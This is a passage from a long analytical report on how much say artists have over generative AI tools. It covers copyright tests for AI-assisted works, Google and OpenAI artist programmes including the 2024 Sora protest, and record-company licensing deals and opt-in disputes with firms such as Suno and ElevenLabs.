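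The Beijing ruling does not bind other Chinese courts, so detailed prompting may not always be enough for copyright in China. The ruling would also give little support to a songwriter who entered one sentence and changed nothing. The factors in Japan's 2024 guidelines similarly include the instructions, the number of attempts, the choice among outputs and any later corrections. South Korea's guidelines are closer to the American position, with protection for the parts that a person has changed or creatively arranged.

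### Does the test ignore creative judgement?

Jason Allen entered 624 prompts, generated nearly 2,500 images at four per prompt, and picked one that later won a prize. Under the US Copyright Office's test, he has no copyright in that image. Someone who feeds a quick drawing into a model can at least claim copyright in the drawing. Artists therefore seem to get credit under the test for visible marks but not for taste, which is much of what a film director or record producer contributes.

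Supporters of "authorship by adoption" hold that a person becomes the author of an unplanned result by deciding to keep it. They can cite a 1951 ruling on engravings, in which the court suggested that an engraver startled by thunder could claim the accidental change. One publishers' group told the Copyright Office that prompting until the output looks right is no different from dabbing paint on a canvas until the picture looks right.

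The Office answers that effort, visible or not, does not count under its test. The artist might spend a minute on the drawing and several weeks on the prompts, but only the drawing puts the artist's own lines into the picture. The startled engraver also made the mark by hand. The law professor Daniel Gervais compares someone who chooses an output to a buyer who goes to a gallery looking for an elephant at sunset and finds a painting that fits, since the buyer may have excellent taste but did not make the painting.

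This answers the complaint about effort, but only partly answers the one about judgement. The Office does protect judgement when someone arranges many generated images in a comic, because it can protect the arrangement separately from the images. With a single image, protecting the choice would amount to protecting everything the model generated in it. This distinction is coherent, but it leaves little protection for artists such as Dadabots, who deliberately let a model choose the notes, unless they can claim some other part of the work.

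The Office also has a policy reason for leaving the law as it is. It fears that large numbers of quickly generated works could crowd out human authors, and that extra protection would make this worse. Supporters of more protection argue that it would encourage people to create more works for the public to enjoy. But generative AI has so far grown very quickly without it, which favours the Office's position.

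Artists may find this standard easier to meet as tools improve. The Copyright Office told the Colorado court that Allen's case does not concern models released since early 2025, some of which let users edit an image through successive requests in plain English. If an artist asks such a model to move a lamp and make it green, and it changes nothing else, the artist's judgement is visible in the picture. If the model also redesigned the room to make it look better, that would weaken the artist's claim.

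## What can artists decide in the companies' own programmes?

An artist who can move one lamp in a generated picture without changing the rest has more control over the picture, and perhaps a better claim to copyright in it. But the company that owns the model decides whether to offer that control. Google and OpenAI have run early-access programmes in which selected artists try experimental tools and comment on them. These artists choose what to make and can suggest features, and some of their suggestions have become products. The companies decide which suggestions to build, and have kept the decisions about training data, payment and release.

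### Google's music programmes

In 2023 Google created Music AI Sandbox, a set of tools for invited musicians, and shared it through YouTube's Music AI Incubator, where musicians, songwriters and producers try the company's latest models. In October 2024, Google DeepMind said the next version would keep "popular features", such as making loops and regenerating part of a track, and would add a multi-track view. Testers may therefore have influenced the Sandbox just by using some features more than others.

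Google DeepMind let more American musicians sign up for its Music AI Sandbox from April 2025, according to *Music AI Sandbox, now with new features and broader access* (2025). Create makes new parts from a description and can set the musician's own lyrics to music, Extend continues a clip the musician has uploaded or generated, and Edit changes all or part of a clip. Google DeepMind wrote that musicians' input had "guided our development", but did not connect any of these tools to a particular musician or request.

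Google also published comments from four musicians. Two particularly liked Extend, one of them because it helped with writer's block. Another, Adrie, had "mixed feelings about AI" and thought music would always need a human touch. Google deserves credit for printing this, but all four were reacting to tools that already existed.

A programme announced in May 2026 offers more regular contact. *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* (Forsgren, 2026) describes a partnership between Google and Believe, a company that develops musicians' careers. Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore choose artists and producers to meet every week with the team behind Flow Music, Google's songwriting and music-generation tool. These "ambassadors" can share feedback and influence the product's future.

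Weekly meetings should reveal problems that a single workshop would miss, and ambassadors can ask for changes such as better control over a chorus. However, Google has already trained the model behind Flow Music, so the ambassadors are joining too late to help decide whose songs it learned from. Forsgren says the model was trained on material that Google and YouTube have a right to use under their terms of service, agreements with partners and the law.

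### Residencies for filmmakers and musicians

Google's film programme, Flow Sessions, began as a pilot in September 2025. Google offered a group of filmmakers unlimited use of Flow, mentoring and lessons in AI (Doyle, 2025, *We're introducing Flow Sessions and our first filmmaker in residence*). Their mentor, Henry Daubrez, had made a short film with Flow while Google was developing it. He joined the Google Labs team as its filmmaker in residence, to help shape the tool and to make videos that show off its features.

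Four groups had completed the programme by July 2026, when it lasted six weeks, according to Google's *Take a look at short films created by our latest group* (2026). Flow Music now has a similar residency. *See some of the work from Google Flow and Flow Music Sessions* (Doyle, 2026) presents visual works and custom audio tools by artists from the two programmes.

| Programme | Who selected the artists | What Google offered them | What they could influence |
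|---|---|---|---|
| Music AI Incubator and the early Sandbox, from 2023 | Google and YouTube | Early access | Experimental music tools, through feedback |
| Wider Sandbox access, 2025 | Google, after musicians signed up | Access to the new tools | Later versions, through feedback |
| Flow Sessions, from 2025 | Google | Unlimited access, mentoring and lessons | Their own films |
| Flow Music ambassadors, 2026 | Believe and TuneCore | Weekly meetings with the product team | Later versions, through feedback |

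Google's announcements of the wider Sandbox access, Flow Sessions and the ambassador scheme do not mention a fee for the artists. They may be paid under private contracts, and Daubrez presumably earns a salary. Unlimited access also has some value for a filmmaker who needs dozens of attempts at a shot. But access helps only artists who want to use the tool, while a fee would also pay them for the time they spend explaining what is wrong with it.

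Google published the results of all these programmes itself, so it chose which comments and films the public saw. Readers can find out what some artists liked, but not which requests Google turned down.

### Features that began with artists

The Infinite Crate, the plugin that brings Lyria RealTime into a DAW, is one of the clearest cases of Google building what musicians wanted. Magenta says the plugin came out of conversations and studio sessions with musicians and producers from several countries. It spares them from connecting separate programs while recording or performing live. Magenta thanks Tommy Cappel for "rigorous testing" but does not credit anyone in particular with the idea.

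The musicians in Krol and colleagues' study repeatedly asked for a tool inside their DAW, but the researchers left that for later work. Google had engineers who could build and release such a tool. In March 2026, the team also hoped future models would accept audio and MIDI, and by June Magenta had released one that did.

Jacob Collier worked on the controls of MusicFX DJ, and his interest in playing with other artists and with audiences inspired its sharing function. Players can send a session to a friend, who can take over the controls and take the music in a different direction.

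These examples are good evidence that artists can influence a company's tools, but Google also stood to gain from granting these requests. A plugin brings its model to more producers, and a sharing function brings in more players. A harder test of artists' influence would be asking for something that would make the company lose money or data, such as the right to remove their recordings from a training set.

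In November 2026, Google credited filmmakers and visual artists with designing five new tools for Flow. According to Sethumadhavan, the tools' uses include keeping a character consistent, adding retro effects and improving phone footage. Designing a tool is a bigger role than commenting on one, but the artists were still working within Flow, which Google remained free to change or close.

Artists may also need less help from engineers now. Users of Flow Music can describe an instrument or effect in ordinary language and have AI write the program for it. Synthtopia's *Google Wants You To Vibe Code Audio Plugins* (2026) reports that they can now export the result to a DAW as a plugin. A producer who wants an unusual echo can therefore make one without first convincing a product team that many other people would use it.

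That gives individual artists a real say over their tools, but it does not change the music model, so a new slider works only if the model can respond to it.

The artists with the most lasting influence on Google's tools seem to be those who work for the company. Daubrez joined the Flow team, and Connie He, who directed *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, works at Google DeepMind. Seth Forsgren started Flow Music, then called ProducerAI, with bandmates and now manages it for Google. They bring an artist's experience to decisions about the tools, but as employees they are poorly placed to bargain with Google on behalf of other artists.

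### The Sora protest

OpenAI showed its video generator Sora to the public in February 2024 but did not release it straight away. It gave several hundred artists free access while it continued to develop the model. On November 26, about twenty of them protested by letting anyone use it.

The protesting artists put a working page on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, together with an open letter. As The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) explains, the page sent visitors' requests to OpenAI's system using login details stored in the page's code. Visitors could make clips of up to ten seconds. The artists had not released the model itself, so OpenAI could cut visitors off by closing the connection, which it did after three hours. It also suspended access for every artist in the programme, including the great majority who had not taken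 part.

In the letter *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that about 300 artists were testing for bugs, giving feedback and doing experimental work without pay for OpenAI, a company worth $150 billion. A few would win a competition and have their films screened, which the group thought was very little compared with the publicity OpenAI would get.

They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it. This limited their control over the output, which is the kind of control companies usually promise. The group concluded that OpenAI cared more about publicity than about creative work or criticism, and called the programme "art washing".

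The protesters were not against AI and said that OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they had been. They encouraged other artists to use open-source video tools or train models on their own material, but admitted that many lack the equipment or skills to do so. They asked the makers of easier tools to pay artists fairly and allow them real freedom of expression.

The letter objected to artists being used as OpenAI's "training data", among other things, but was mostly about the programme. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024), a later account, gave the point more attention. Elwes asked why artists should treat OpenAI's intellectual property as off limits if OpenAI did not treat theirs that way. Elwes had organised the letter with an anonymous activist, and more than a dozen others helped to edit it. The protesters gave up their access to Sora and any part in OpenAI's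 future programmes. Members of the public had made 217 videos before the page stopped working.

### OpenAI's reply and the artists who disagreed

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora by helping the company decide which features and safeguards to work on first. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, quotes the spokesperson saying participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". OpenAI also promised further support through grants and events. According to The Decoder, the company said that artists only had to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details.

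This is a reasonable answer to any suggestion that OpenAI forced artists to work, but a less convincing answer to the complaint about pay. If hundreds of artists did shape Sora, OpenAI gained something valuable from their work, even though they were free to stop. The published replies also did not name any feature that artists had changed.

Those replies also did not directly address the rule about approving videos. There were good reasons for such a rule, since an unfinished model might produce harmful or misleading footage, and OpenAI told Artnet that it was still developing safety measures for wider use. But a company that approves videos for safety can also hold back unflattering ones, and outsiders cannot tell why a video was withheld.

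Some artists disagreed with the protest. André Allen Anjos, a musician who records as RAC and also had access to Sora, said the group did not represent most artists in the programme, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*. He described most of them as "excited about being involved". But a non-disclosure agreement limited what he could say, according to Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at "Unpaid Labor"* (2024).

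The artist Tim Boucher questioned the protesters' surprise and asked why they had signed up. He argued that early access is obviously part of a company's publicity, and that software companies have long relied on unpaid work by their users. He was more sympathetic to the protesters' aims, and thought companies should pay artists who help to build AI tools and listen to them.

His question is fair, though people can learn more about a programme after joining it. The protesters said OpenAI had promised to treat them as testers and creative partners, but they came to see their role differently. The effect on the other testers is harder to defend, because they lost their access even though they had not taken part in the protest.

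C21Media points out that nobody knows how many of the testers agreed with the letter. Twenty out of 300 is about 7%, but testers bound by confidentiality might have kept quiet whatever they thought. More than 630 people had signed by the next morning, according to Quartz, but members of the public could sign too, so the total is little guide to the testers' views.

### What became of Sora

OpenAI continued to work with a smaller group of artists. A programme called Sora Selects presented short films by ten artists and teams, and OpenAI put $3 million into it, according to RightsTech's *Sora Heralds a New Form of Filmmaking* (2025). Will Selviz and Manuel Sainsily, who made one of the films, *Protopica*, later discussed it at an OpenAI event.

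If all the money had gone to the filmmakers, the average would have been $300,000 per artist or team, which is far from "minimal compensation", but some of it may well have paid for events and staff. The programme also fits the letter's complaint that OpenAI would reward only a few of the artists. The programme was probably not a response to the protest, since RightsTech reported in February 2025 that OpenAI had been building relationships with these artists for ten months.

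OpenAI released Sora 2 and a new app in September 2025, but announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. The model used a lot of scarce computing power, and the company wanted to focus on fewer products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* adds that the app had been losing popularity. OpenAI's researchers would keep working on simulating the physical world, but for robotics.

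OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on April 26, 2026. It set September 24 as the closing date for the API that let other companies' software use the model, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Artists who had helped to improve Sora, or had learned to make films with it, lost access to it because OpenAI had more profitable or promising uses for its computers.

Sora may return as a tool for professionals. In October, *消息称 OpenAI 计划"复活"Sora* (杨, 2026) summarised a report by The Information that OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up that makes AI video technology for film production. The start-up's founders are the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of Sora research Bill Peebles and Dropbox's former finance chief Sujay Jaswa. They had not agreed terms with OpenAI, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's parameters. A company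 that sells only to filmmakers would have good reason to listen to them, but the negotiations are between OpenAI and the founders.

### Why companies share so little power

Interviews with people inside AI companies help to explain why these programmes stop at feedback. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people from commercial AI laboratories and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They asked about involving the public in general, not artists in particular. The interviewees mostly liked the idea, but could describe few projects that had put it into practice. They most often mentioned consultation, usually with experts, about a product's design or ease of use.

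One obstacle was that building a relationship with a community takes time and money before it produces anything a company can use. Many of the staff also had no training in this work, and it was unclear who was responsible for it. Participation tended to start when one team had a particular design problem, and the company did not necessarily reward the people who organised it. As a result, lessons from one project often did not reach the next team.

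Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned. Some interviewees worried about bad publicity, and one said that details of the methods could be valuable intellectual property. This may partly explain why Google names the features it built with musicians but not the requests it refused.

In the most worrying account, from a project that had enough money, the interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. Participants have no real influence if their opinions count only when they agree with the company. One account does not show that this happens often, but neither consultation nor a long-running programme protects participants from it.

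Interviewees found it especially hard to involve the public in general-purpose AI, because the same model could affect people in so many ways. Artists' programmes largely avoid this difficulty. A musician who has just tried a plugin can say exactly what went wrong, and interviewees on product teams said that clear goals brought clearer feedback. But questions about training data may never come up in such narrow conversations. One industry interviewee thought "the public should have a say" on those questions, because people who posted pictures in 2007 could not have known that a model would use them.

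Groves and colleagues worked at a research institute that takes no money from technology companies. Most of the people they interviewed were already interested in participation, so if even these people had seen few serious projects, there were probably not many. But the study included only twelve people, and the interviews took place before most of the programmes for artists began.

Google's more recent programmes suggest that contact with artists has become less haphazard, because weekly meetings, or four residencies in less than a year, take money, staff and planning. However, Groves and colleagues also found that participation gave people no power to make decisions, and Google has not said that its ambassadors or residents have any.

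### How to recognise participation-washing

Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed raised participation-washing unprompted, and others worried about exploiting participants. One described using people's knowledge as a "marketing veneer" for responsible AI. The Sora protesters made a similar accusation of art washing.

Whether a programme is participation-washing depends on what the company claims about artists' involvement, not just on whether it publicises it. Artists often want publicity too, and a company can truthfully advertise a feature that musicians asked for. Google has good grounds for saying that musicians wanted The Infinite Crate. But if it used their involvement to suggest that musicians approve of how it trained Lyria, it would be claiming far more than they had agreed to.

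Broad claims are the hardest to check. Google says it created Music AI Sandbox "in close collaboration with musicians". That may be true, but a reader cannot tell whether the musicians changed the tool's basic design or only tried out finished features. A company could make such a claim much more believable by publishing a list of the musicians' requests, what happened to each one, and the reasons for any refusals. It could keep the musicians anonymous and leave out anything that would help its competitors.

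Freedom to criticise matters as well. If a company must approve what artists publish and binds them to secrecy, their praise is weak evidence that the programme is good, because artists who disagree may have to keep quiet. Anjos may have been right about the other Sora testers, but the public had no good way to find out, partly because of OpenAI's confidentiality rules.

### The companies' case

The companies can fairly say that most of these tools would not exist without their models. Few musicians can afford to train a model like Lyria. Even the Sora protesters, who recommended open-source alternatives, accepted that not everyone could run them. A company that spends heavily on a model and is responsible for any harm it causes also has good reason to make the final decision about its release.

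Artists can gain a lot from early access. They can try new techniques before other people, use expensive computers for free and ask for changes while the engineers are still working. Forsgren says that Google does not claim ownership of original content made with Flow Music. Joining is voluntary, and a musician who enjoys the tool and gets a good song out of it may consider that a fair exchange for some feedback.

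However, the models also depend on artists, since they learn from existing music, pictures and films. The companies' investment entitles them to a large say in what happens to their models, but it does not justify giving the people who made the training material no say.

The case for not paying testers is weaker. Google DeepMind researchers paid comedians £100 an hour. At that rate, ten ambassadors who each met a product team for an hour a week would cost £52,000 a year, a tiny sum for Google. Pay would let more artists afford to take part, including those who do not expect to use the product, though it would not give artists a vote.

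### Artists who refuse

Like academic workshops, company programmes mostly attract artists who are willing to use the tools. By contrast, most of the 15 queer artists in the United States interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) rarely or never used generative AI. The interviews covered how it was affecting their communities, and the artists' fields included fan fiction, textiles, music and game design. Eight never used generative AI, six rarely did and one sometimes did. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it.

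Many participants valued art as something people make with and for one another, often outside the market. They felt that generative AI worked against this by exploiting workers and taking art without permission. Their objections were not mainly about missing controls, and better controls would not address them. The participants did see some limited uses for the technology, and were interested in the strange pictures that surreal image models can produce.

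Taylor and colleagues open with an example of what can go wrong. The artist Keith Haring, who died of AIDS, left one of his last paintings unfinished to show how the disease cut lives short. In late 2023, someone posted a version that AI had completed. The software may have matched Haring's style well, but filling the empty part of the canvas destroyed the point of the painting.

Refusing AI can take organisation and continuing effort. Writers of fan fiction have taken their stories off public sites to keep them out of training data. Others have published sexually explicit stories to make the data less useful. Moderators of online art communities have restricted AI-generated work. These artists are trying to influence how companies use their work from outside the companies' programmes, but they cannot directly make a developer comply.

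The study is small, and Taylor and colleagues recruited participants through Reddit and Twitter, so it cannot show how common such views are. The participants also associated generative AI mainly with prompt-based systems such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, so some might feel differently about an instrument trained only on their own recordings. Some evidence suggests that programmes could miss certain groups in particular. Taylor and colleagues cite an American survey in which women and transgender, non-binary and disabled people had more negative attitudes to AI than other groups.

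Inviting more queer artists into an early-access programme would therefore solve only part of the problem. They might persuade a company to correct stereotypes in the pictures its tool makes or loosen a filter that blocks their work. But an artist who does not want a model trained on their drawings at all would still be asked only how to improve it. To learn from such artists, a company would have to pay for their time without asking them to use the tool, and let them discuss whether it should use their work.

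## What happens to artists' wishes when the tools are licensed and sold to everyone?

A company can ask a few dozen artists what to build, but it can't pay for a large model by selling only to them. Working musicians often want precise help with part of a job, such as a new bass line or two quieter bars. Probably far more people would like to type a sentence and get a finished song. Companies have put some of the musicians' features into products for this wider market, but these products can also replace music that someone would have paid a musician to make. Record companies negotiate many of the licences for training data, and artists' organisations complain that their members have little say in them.

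In early 2026, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, announced that the company had two million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue, according to giacomo.mov's *Suno Hits $300M as Artists Declare War on AI*. That is about $150 per subscriber a year. The figures don't show whether producers who need a drum part pay more than people who want a birthday song. Other companies are also pursuing fans. Spotify is considering charging $4 to $5 a month for its AI covers and remixes tool, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026).

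### Lyria 3.5 as a musician's tool

Google released its music model Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music on July 29, 2026. Google (2026) promised more complex melodies, better lyrics, more expressive singing, and easier control over tempo and duration. The tempo control addresses one of the main complaints of the producers in Ronchini and colleagues' study.

By early September, people worldwide could also use the model in the Gemini app, Google's general-purpose assistant. Programmers can connect it to their own software through an API, and they can supply lyrics, mark the verses and choruses, and set when instruments enter (Constantin, 2026, *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*). Google's *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model* describes a similar "Composer mode" for the previous version, in which users build a song section by section and set each section's timing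 and intensity. A songwriter can therefore ask for a cello 42 seconds into the song, but the model still chooses the cello's notes.

Constantin reports that each request is handled separately, so users can't edit a clip with a second prompt. A songwriter who dislikes only the cello has to generate the whole track again. Google already offered partial editing in Music AI Sandbox, so it could probably offer it more widely.

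Musicians can also use Lyria for one element of a larger work. Yung Spielburg used it to make unusual sounds for the score of *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. Google DeepMind's *Lyria* says these sounds could not have been made any other way. That claim is hard to check, but the model is clearly useful to composers who want strange new sounds.

### The same model as a competitor

Google DeepMind also advertises Lyria for "background ambience" and for tracks that match the exact length of a project. It has put the model into Google Vids, a program for making videos at work, and into a tool that makes soundtracks for YouTube's short videos. Some musicians earn their living making music like this, including Hyper Music, the duo that worked with Sony's researchers on BassNet.

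Suppose a composer writes one short piece a month for each of ten clients, charging $300 per piece and earning $3,000. Lyria halves the time each piece takes, so the composer could now write 20 a month. But four of the clients start generating their own music in Gemini, and the composer's income falls to $1,800. The composer would be better off only if they found new clients, won better-paid work or valued the free time more than the lost income.

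These numbers are invented, and the loss might be much smaller. Many people who make a song in Gemini would never have hired a musician. Clients with large budgets may still want someone who understands the film and can take responsibility for the result. Musicians who make inexpensive music to a simple brief are probably most at risk.

Google DeepMind writes that AI should "enhance human creativity, not replace it" and that it consults artists about safeguards. Lyria 3.5 blocks requests for particular artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics, and adds an inaudible watermark to its tracks. These measures make it harder to impersonate a singer or pass off generated music as a recording, but they don't protect a session singer who loses work to a generated voice that copies no particular artist. One of Google DeepMind's sample prompts is for a "deep male baritone vocal" over an electric piano,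 which a client might once have hired a singer and a pianist to record.

### One product for two markets

Suno has put professional features into a product for the general public. Its version 6, released on September 9, 2026, lets users edit part of a song, isolate sounds and combine material from several sources. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Warner, BMG, and Believe Partnerships* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user replaced a chorus with a gospel choir and kept the rest of the song. In *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, Constantin (2026) regards these as tools for people who already make music. Musicians can therefore get precise controls from a company that makes most of its songs for non-musicians.

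The model may still learn mainly from other people's preferences. Suno generates two versions of each song and uses signals about which one the user preferred to learn what people like, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). If 99 users choose a smooth vocal and one producer chooses a rough one, training on all 100 choices will favour the smooth vocal. Suno partly avoids this problem by selling a second model, v6-wild, which produces less predictable results. But musicians can only choose between the two models, and Suno's engineers decide how the models differ.

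### What a record company can license

Much of the argument over consent comes from the fact that one song involves several rights, and different people control them.

| What the AI company wants to use | Who usually controls it | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| The recording | The record company, or the artist if they release their own music | Training on the sound, or remixing the track |
| The composition, meaning the melody and lyrics | The songwriter and their publisher | Training, or making a new version of the song |
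| The artist's voice, name and likeness | The artist, depending on the country and contract | Imitating the singer |

Contracts vary, but a record company may own a recording outright and still need the singer's permission to imitate their voice. The company can therefore advertise an opt-in for voices while deciding on its own which recordings a model trains on, so an artist who refuses voice imitation may still have their recordings used for training.

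### The record companies' deals

Universal Music Group, the largest record company, announced an agreement with the audio AI company ElevenLabs on September 10, 2026. Fans will be able to remix and combine tracks and make versions with personalised vocals, using music from "participating artists". The companies will also develop audio tools for artists and songwriters (Hinkle, 2026, *UNIVERSAL MUSIC GROUP AND ELEVENLABS ANNOUNCE MULTI-YEAR STRATEGIC AGREEMENT*). The fan platform comes first, and the announcement gives no details of the tools for artists.

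ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) reports that the companies' platform will draw only on artists who opt in, and that Universal promised to pay them fairly. Universal's announcement gives no rates and does not explain whether artists can allow remixes but refuse AI training. Universal negotiated the agreement and chose the partner. Angelo's *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (2026) points out that Universal benefits too, because deals like this turn AI companies from defendants into paying customers.

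The agreement with the chip maker NVIDIA has the strongest language about co-design. Universal Music Group (2026) said in January that an artist incubator would bring together artists, songwriters and producers to "co-design and test" new tools. It also planned to involve musicians through its studios, including Abbey Road in London. Other parts of the project are for listeners, including a plan to extend an NVIDIA model that analyses whole songs so that fans can search for music by mood or story.

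Testing tools in a working studio should reveal problems that a short workshop would miss. But Universal did not say who would choose the incubator's members, whether they would be paid, or what would happen if they rejected a tool. Without the right to refuse a tool, they would be advisers, which is the "placation" rung of Arnstein's ladder.

Stability AI, which develops image and audio models, has made similar promises with two record companies. In October 2025, it said its alliance with Universal would "center artists in the development process" and prioritize their feedback (Stability AI, 2025). Three weeks later, it announced that it would work directly with artists alongside Warner Music Group (Stability AI, 2025). Neither announcement named a musician who had taken part or gave artists a vote.

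Stability has since released Stable Audio 3.0, the kind of tool many musicians have asked for. Stability AI (2026) describes it as a family of open-weight models, trained on fully licensed data, that work inside a DAW through a plugin. Musicians who download the models are less exposed to a sudden closure like Sora's. The company does not say whether the artists from Universal or Warner influenced any of this.

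### When record companies own part of the AI company

In August 2026, Universal, Warner and Sony Music bought shares in Stability AI as part of a $76 million funding round. According to *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model* (Dina, 2026), Stability did not disclose its valuation, and Sony had not announced a partnership with it. The five board members Stability named include the filmmaker James Cameron, but it described none of them as a musician or a record company's representative.

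The investment gives the record companies a reason to care whether Stability's tools succeed, and may give them some influence over its plans. Their interests can also conflict, because as licensors they should want high fees, but as shareholders they benefit if Stability's costs stay low. Gains on the shares are also harder to divide among artists than licence fees, since a fee may be tied to particular recordings, while a rise in the share price doesn't come from any one song. Stability's announcement does not mention artists sharing in such a gain.

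The record companies would argue that their stake lets them push for licensed training and better tools, which individual musicians could hardly do. They may be right, but artists would have more reason to believe them if the companies published a rule for sharing profits before they made any.

### Warner, Believe and Suno

Warner settled its copyright lawsuit against Suno in November 2025. Under the settlement, Suno promised to replace its old models with licensed ones, which it did when it released version 6. ArtistDirect reports that Warner selected the recordings for training. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, said artists and songwriters could choose whether new AI songs may use their names, likenesses, voices and compositions, according to Barchart's *Warner Music Group and Suno Forge Groundbreaking Partnership*. His list does not include training on recordings.

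The agreement with Believe, which distributes music for independent artists, seems to give artists more choice. Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* reports that the models will include music from participating artists and labels, and that artists who consent will be paid. Artists and labels can also choose whether to join future products. However, if an independent label signs up, its artists' choice may still depend on what their contracts allow the label to do.

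| Deal | What the company decides | What the artist decides | What is public about payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and ElevenLabs | The partner, the licence and the products | Whether to join the fan platform | A promise of fair pay, with no rates |
| Universal and NVIDIA | The research aims and how to use the catalogue | What to tell the developers in the incubator | A shared aim of paying rights holders |
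| Universal, Warner and Stability AI | The partnerships and investments | What feedback to give | New revenue for artists, with no rates |
| Warner and Suno | Which recordings to use for training | Whether new songs can use their voice, likeness or compositions | Revenue sharing with rights holders |
| Believe and Suno | The overall agreement | Whether to take part, unless their label decides | Pay for those who consent, with no rates |

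Companies can truthfully say that they share revenue with artists, whether an artist receives a lot, a little or nothing. Suppose an AI service earns $100 from remixes of one song and passes $40 to the record company. An artist whose contract gives them 20% of that receives $8, while one with a 50% share receives $20. If the artist hasn't yet earned back an advance, the company may keep the artist's share and subtract it from the debt.

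Constantin writes that labels are paid from the launch of version 6, while artists have to wait for a product that does not exist yet.

### The dispute over default opt-ins

On June 22, 2026, a coalition of artists', songwriters' and managers' organisations published an open letter to record companies and publishers. The European Music Managers Alliance (EMMA) co-ordinated the letter, and 31 groups signed it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against ‘misuse’*. In EMMA's *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*, the groups complain that major companies have written to tell artists they will be opted in to AI uses by default, and that new contracts make AI clauses a standard condition of signing.

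Both this account and the companies' talk of opt-ins may be accurate, though they seem to conflict. MMF Aotearoa (2026), the New Zealand managers' group and a signatory, says companies often ask for consent to use an artist's voice but not to train a model on the music. Kyncl's list for Warner fits that description. An artist may therefore have a choice about vocal imitation but not about training.

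The groups want artists to give active, specific consent to each use, with no penalty for refusing. They also want to know what percentage goes to the creator, the record company and the AI company, how long permission lasts, and how to withdraw it. A company can remove a song from a remix service in a day, but removing its influence from a finished model may require retraining the model without it. An artist who agrees to training therefore needs to know whether withdrawal would affect the current model or only the next one.

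The IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, replied that its members have taken different approaches but all want to stop unauthorised use and return money to artists and songwriters. It pointed out that they had sued infringers, pushed for legislation and developed licences. This is a good defence of the companies' role, since few musicians could afford to sue Suno, and Warner's lawsuit led to a licensed model. But the IFPI did not address the complaint about default opt-ins.

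Letting record companies decide is faster than asking every singer, songwriter and publisher about every track, and an AI company might otherwise prefer to train on music from a library with simpler contracts. But a company can collect permissions gradually, starting with the artists who agree, as Believe's deal suggests. Complete Music Update (2026) explains that major companies sometimes want to postpone questions about consent and pay while a new business develops. Creators' groups want to settle these questions before the companies have built their business around other terms.

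Even an opt-in for the artist named on the cover can leave out other musicians on the recording, such as a guitarist on a singer's track. In early June, the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they licensed recordings featuring its members to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting those members.

### The campaign against Suno

Artists' representatives had made a broader attack on Suno after its settlement with Warner but before the licensed models arrived. Their letter, *Say No to Suno*, first appeared on the blog The Trichordist on February 23, 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign*. The seven signatories, including Ron Gubitz of the Music Artists Coalition, Tift Merritt and the songwriter Helienne Lindvall, accuse the company of taking artists' work without permission and flooding streaming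 services with music that competes with that work.

Their argument about flooding depends on how many streaming services divide their money. In a simplified version, each artist receives

payment = royalty pool × artist's streams / all streams

Suppose a royalty pool of $1,000,000 is split evenly across 100 million streams. An artist with 100,000 streams receives $1,000. If generated songs add 10 million streams and the pool doesn't grow, the same artist receives about $909, or 9% less, for the same number of streams. Licensing the training data does not prevent this, because a generated song takes the same share of the pool per stream whether or not the training data was licensed.

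The letter's evidence on fraud is weaker. The signatories say the streaming service Deezer found that 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks on its platform are fraudulent, for example because software plays them to collect royalties. They also say Suno generates 7 million tracks a day. These figures make it reasonable to ask what Suno does to prevent fraud, but they don't show how many of the fraudulent streams came from Suno's users.

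The signatories also go too far when they say the economic value of a Suno song lies solely with Suno because generated music is largely ineligible for copyright. If nobody owns the copyright in a generated part, Suno doesn't own it either, and a songwriter who supplied their own melody or lyrics may still have a claim to those. The signatories do welcome "responsible AI" as a creative tool and as a way for fans to explore artists' work.

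Before the letter, Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, had argued that closed services are "walled gardens" that keep people from enjoying music fully. The signatories replied that gardens have walls for a good reason. Musicians may be divided on this. A closed service keeps generated music inside it, which protects recording artists from competition on streaming platforms. But a producer who wants to use a generated bass line in a digital audio workstation needs to export it. Suno's monthly download limit is a compromise between these interests, and it may restrict a busy producer more than a casual user.

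According to AI Musicpreneur, Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, defended the company's safeguards, saying it does not use artists' names as a category of training data and is developing watermarks and ways to detect impersonation. Leaving out names makes it harder to request an imitation of a particular singer, but it does not remove that singer's recordings from the training data or show that anyone gave permission to use them. Suno has admitted in court that it obtained audio from YouTube for training.

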